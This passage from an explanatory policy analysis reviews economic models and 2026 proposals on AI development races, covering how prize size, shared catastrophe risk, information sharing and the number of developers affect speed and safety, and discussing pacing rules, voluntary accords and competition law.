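Suppose two teams with capabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 know each other's strength. If losing is as bad as a disaster, the weaker team will cut its safety to zero for any chance of winning. The stronger team can then afford a safety level of only 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. If losing to a safe winner is worth half as much as winning, the weaker team has something to protect. The stronger team can then afford a level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster falls to 80%. In general, up to a maximum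 of 1,

winner's safety level = winner's lead in capability ÷ share of the prize that the loser misses

A bigger gap between winning and losing and a smaller lead therefore both make this race more dangerous. Suppose a law that permits distillation halves that gap and also halves the lead, from 0.1 to 0.05. The two effects cancel, and the winner's safety level stays at 0.1.

The 2016 model assumes that even the tiniest advantage guarantees a win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) adds luck and finds that races are generally more dangerous when small leads decide them, because cutting corners on safety is then a more reliable way to win. The paper also qualifies the 2016 model's best-known result, that a race becomes more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less,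 while teams that learn they are close cut corners. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are decisive.

In the 2016 model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues more realistically let the loser's system cause one too, and find that this makes the race riskier. This is because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and because each team is tempted to rely on the other's caution.

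### Computing, danger and a contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race among three developers that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field.

Each developer spends a fixed 5% of its computing on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between serving customers and research that makes its models more capable. Total computing doubles every six months, and quadrupling research computing only doubles the speed of progress. A developer that cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its computing therefore finishes in 22 months instead of 18.

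The danger at any moment comes partly from having a capable model in use and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both:

monthly hazard = (danger of the current model + danger of each advance × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.

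Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also exposes people to dangerous models for longer. When developers spend half their computing on capability research, an extra month lowers H by about 0.108 through better safety knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure. Speed therefore reduces safety in this model, but only because safety research works. If the research produced no knowledge, delay would only lengthen the exposure, and neither a developer nor a regulator would have a reason to slow down.

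Developers also compete for a commercial prize. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time instead of a third. A developer that loses keeps the rest of its business. But a catastrophe caused by any one developer destroys the value of all three, and each ignores the two-thirds of the damage that falls on the others.

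A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers H by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at 50%, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for everyone, nobody could gain a lead and the rule would take account of all the danger, so the threshold would be r alone, or 0.25%.

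When the developers race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint profits, they finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. That rule doesn't account for the public's losses in a catastrophe or what customers lose by waiting for better models.

### Three sizes of prize

Gan reports the effect of changing only the prize in the model. The first column and some of the finishing times follow from Gan's formulas.

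| Prize, compared with what a losing developer keeps | Prize's share of everything at stake | Computing spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 3 times | 50% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 9 times | 75% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3 times, with a common rule | 50% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A bigger prize makes developers move faster and the race more dangerous. The effect weakens as developers approach the limit of 95% of their computing, because safety research takes the rest. A tax that took the same percentage of every developer's profits would not slow this race, because it would shrink the prize and the loser's business by the same proportion. To slow the race, a measure would have to reduce what the leader earns relative to the others.

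The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing developers spend half their computing on capability research, and chose κ to fit. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest must be if developers race at this speed, but doesn't predict that they will. Because the payoffs guarantee that a bigger prize brings more speed, only the size of the effect is informative, and it depends on the assumed inputs.

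The results depend most on the assumed risk. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers that chance to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. If the prize stopped depending on speed, 69% of the gap would close, compared with 91% in the main case. If developers already had to count all the danger they create, ending the contest would close 20% of the gap, compared with 39%. The average of these two shares falls from 65% to 44%, so at lower risk the danger that developers ignore matters more than the contest for the prize.

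If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because developers would spend more than half their computing on capability research even without a contest. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, but those estimates are not for a race at full speed, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Publishing findings and attracting newcomers

In Gan's model, developers would slow down to the pace of the common rule if each published every finding immediately. Extra research by one developer would then bring all three to the finish sooner, without giving it a lead. That developer's gain from finishing sooner and the danger it bears would rise in the same proportion as everyone else's, so it would weigh them as the common rule does.

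Real open releases differ greatly from this. A developer that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and research it never publishes is still worth racing for. Open-weight releases do not reveal everything about how to train the next model. Findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. Patents would not help either, because applications stay secret for 18 months, as long as the whole race in Gan's main case.

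Sharing could also attract newcomers, which Gan's model leaves out because it fixes the number of developers at three. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) In their model, when the same total resources are spread among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

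When enough firms are racing, they keep going even though winning has a negative expected value. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of ending in disaster, which would cost every firm $20 billion, and otherwise earns the winner $10 billion. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose $2 billion. But if two rivals will continue regardless, a firm expects to lose $8 billion by dropping out and only $6 billion by staying in with a one-in-three chance of winning. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the race.

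Weaker exclusivity could therefore speed up the race. In Gan's formula, cutting the prize from three times to twice what a loser keeps lowers the threshold from 8.3% to 6.8%, and developers would use about a quarter of their computing for capability research instead of half. If easier copying then brought in a fourth developer, the threshold would rise to 8.5%, and the race would be slightly faster than before the law changed.

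That calculation assumes that each developer causes a smaller share of a fixed total danger as the number of developers grows. If each instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down when others join. In the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five, the total danger still rose.

### Releasing early, or waiting for someone else to

Developers also choose when to release a finished AI system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a system now or test it first. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the later market.

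Suppose an early release costs a firm $2 billion on average, because liability for accidents exceeds early sales, and the later market is worth $7 billion. If both firms wait for test results, each earns $3.5 billion. A firm that releases early while its rival waits gets 80% of the market and earns $3.6 billion. Its rival would then earn $1.4 billion by waiting and $1.5 billion by releasing early too, so both release early and earn $1.5 billion each. If the first firm got only 70% of the market, it would earn $2.9 billion by going first, and both would wait, so in this example a modest cut in the advantage of being first is enough to stop the rush.

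The opposite problem arises when testing is unreliable and real use is a much better guide to whether a system is safe. Each firm then prefers to let its rival release first and learn from the result, so too few release early. Choi and colleagues find that a rush to release becomes more likely as the firms' systems become more alike, because the leader's advantage is worth most when both systems turn out to be safe. Distillation probably makes systems more alike, so permitting it could strengthen the pressure to rush even while reducing the first firm's advantage.

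Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability so that firms weigh harm as society does, and reducing first-mover advantages where possible. They also support direct regulation, because governments have few ways to change those advantages. In their model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, so the results apply better to accidents and misuse than to a permanent loss of control.

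Firms may also hold back because a disaster would ruin them too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk losing all future profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when this risk is low, and it cannot last when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

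Suppose the firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race, but safety knowledge can support only half that speed. If both slow to that speed, their profits grow by 10% a year without the danger, so both would be better off than if they raced, provided racing carried more than about a 10% yearly chance of disaster. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because one that secretly speeds up can build a large lead before its rival responds. Trade secrecy protects a developer's lead, but it also makes it harder for firms to agree to go slower.

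### Evidence from spending and from a game

AI developers appear to invest more than is efficient. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI investment as a contest for a few dominant positions. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, it estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times that level when demand responds less to price.

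This is the best available estimate of how much competition raises spending on AI, but it depends on the assumption that competition caused the extra spending. Higher spending also doesn't necessarily reduce safety, since developers can use extra computing for safety research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of disaster when there are few firms and raises it when there are many.

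Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed pairs of people in a simple race. Players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step per round, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, while each round earned players 0.6 to 2.4 points. The larger the share of Unsafe choices a winner had made, the more likely they were to lose everything, up to a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

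The main analysis covered 338 people. Players in the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often, although the researchers had expected the higher risk to make people more careful. The players' general attitudes to risk made no clear difference either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found, in the fullest versions of this analysis, that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90% higher if the opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than those ahead, but this result is weaker, because it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another.

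A small lead was enough to win this game. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would tie and get 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who never did would win by half a step, with a 10% chance of losing everything, and would have an expected score of 99 points. A player who suspects the opponent will do this has good reason to do it too.

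The experiment is only weak evidence about the effect of a bigger prize, because every pair competed for the same 100 points. Only the winner faced the danger, so nobody could harm an opponent by taking risks. Pham and colleagues had AI models play the game in groups of up to five, and adding players had no consistent effect. Their tests showed that a model could recall the rules and still lose track of the race, so their result is weak evidence about companies.

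### Limiting speed directly

In 2026 several groups proposed limiting the speed of AI development. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

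In Gan's model, one developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If one of the three cut its capability research to 5% of its computing, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 44%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 65%. If a rule held all three to 5%, the chance would be 40%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about one company acting alone, and find that its rivals should slow down if it can credibly commit to being careful. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is more than three times what a loser keeps, and by speeding up if it is less.

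The most detailed plan comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group published in August. It suggests starting with the simplest of four measures and moving towards the harder ones, with a choice between the second and the third:

1. A temporary pause on making models more capable.
2. A rule that companies spend at least, say, 70% of their computing on serving customers and 25% on safety research.
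3. A ban on using AI models less than about nine months old for AI research.
4. A limit on how much risk each company may create, which outside assessors would estimate.

The second measure leaves 5% of computing for capability research, which would lengthen the 18-month race to about 33 months according to Gan's formula. The third measure would have a large effect if the pace of late 2026 continued, because on the TasteVal trend a nine-month-old model is only an eighth as efficient at designing experiments as the newest one.

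If companies' capability research were limited, they could try to pass some of it off as safety research. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes making them publish nearly all the code and results from their safety work, so that rivals would also get any capability advance hidden there. But if the rule is too strict, companies may keep their best methods out of the safety work, which would make it less useful.

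Limiting risk is closest to what regulators want, because it slows companies only when slowing them helps. It also depends on assessors who can credibly quantify a danger nobody has yet experienced. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

Gan also calculated the best common rule that delays the finish by no more than a year. In the model, it gives a 47% chance of catastrophe after 30 months, nearly the same as cutting the prize to a third (49% after 29 months). In practice, a limit on computing is easier to define and check than a two-thirds cut in the value of leading the industry. Changing the patent term would not reduce the prize nearly that much. Letting rivals distil models freely might, but with the side effects described above.

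Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, question a general slowdown because it could delay new medicines and economic growth. They would instead set thresholds in advance for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to safety work or to wider use of existing models. They also want the government to help American companies prevent distillation, which would better protect developers' leads even though the thresholds might slow their research.

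Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes the risks worse but objects to the industry regulating itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A rule that held every developer to the same pace would tend to preserve any existing lead.

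The companies' commitments so far do not limit how fast they develop AI. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. They have until 31 December to hire the auditors (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". At the same event, President Trump backed the rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

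Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because each developer still gains as much from speeding up. The accord could make the race safer if audits led companies to do more safety research. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even with capability research rising from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is hard to sustain because progress is hidden, so audits could also help companies trust each other enough to slow down. But the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results.

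Companies that agreed to limit how fast they develop AI might breach competition law, which generally treats agreements between rivals to hold back as suspect. Gan notes that American guidance calls for judging joint standard-setting case by case, so a safety standard might be lawful where an agreement on prices would not be. A speed limit set by law would avoid this problem, but companies would still be tempted to break it in secret, because a hidden lead is worth most when everyone else is going slowly. Weaker exclusivity would reduce that temptation by making the prize smaller, so it could make a speed limit easier to enforce even where it would do little to slow the race by itself.
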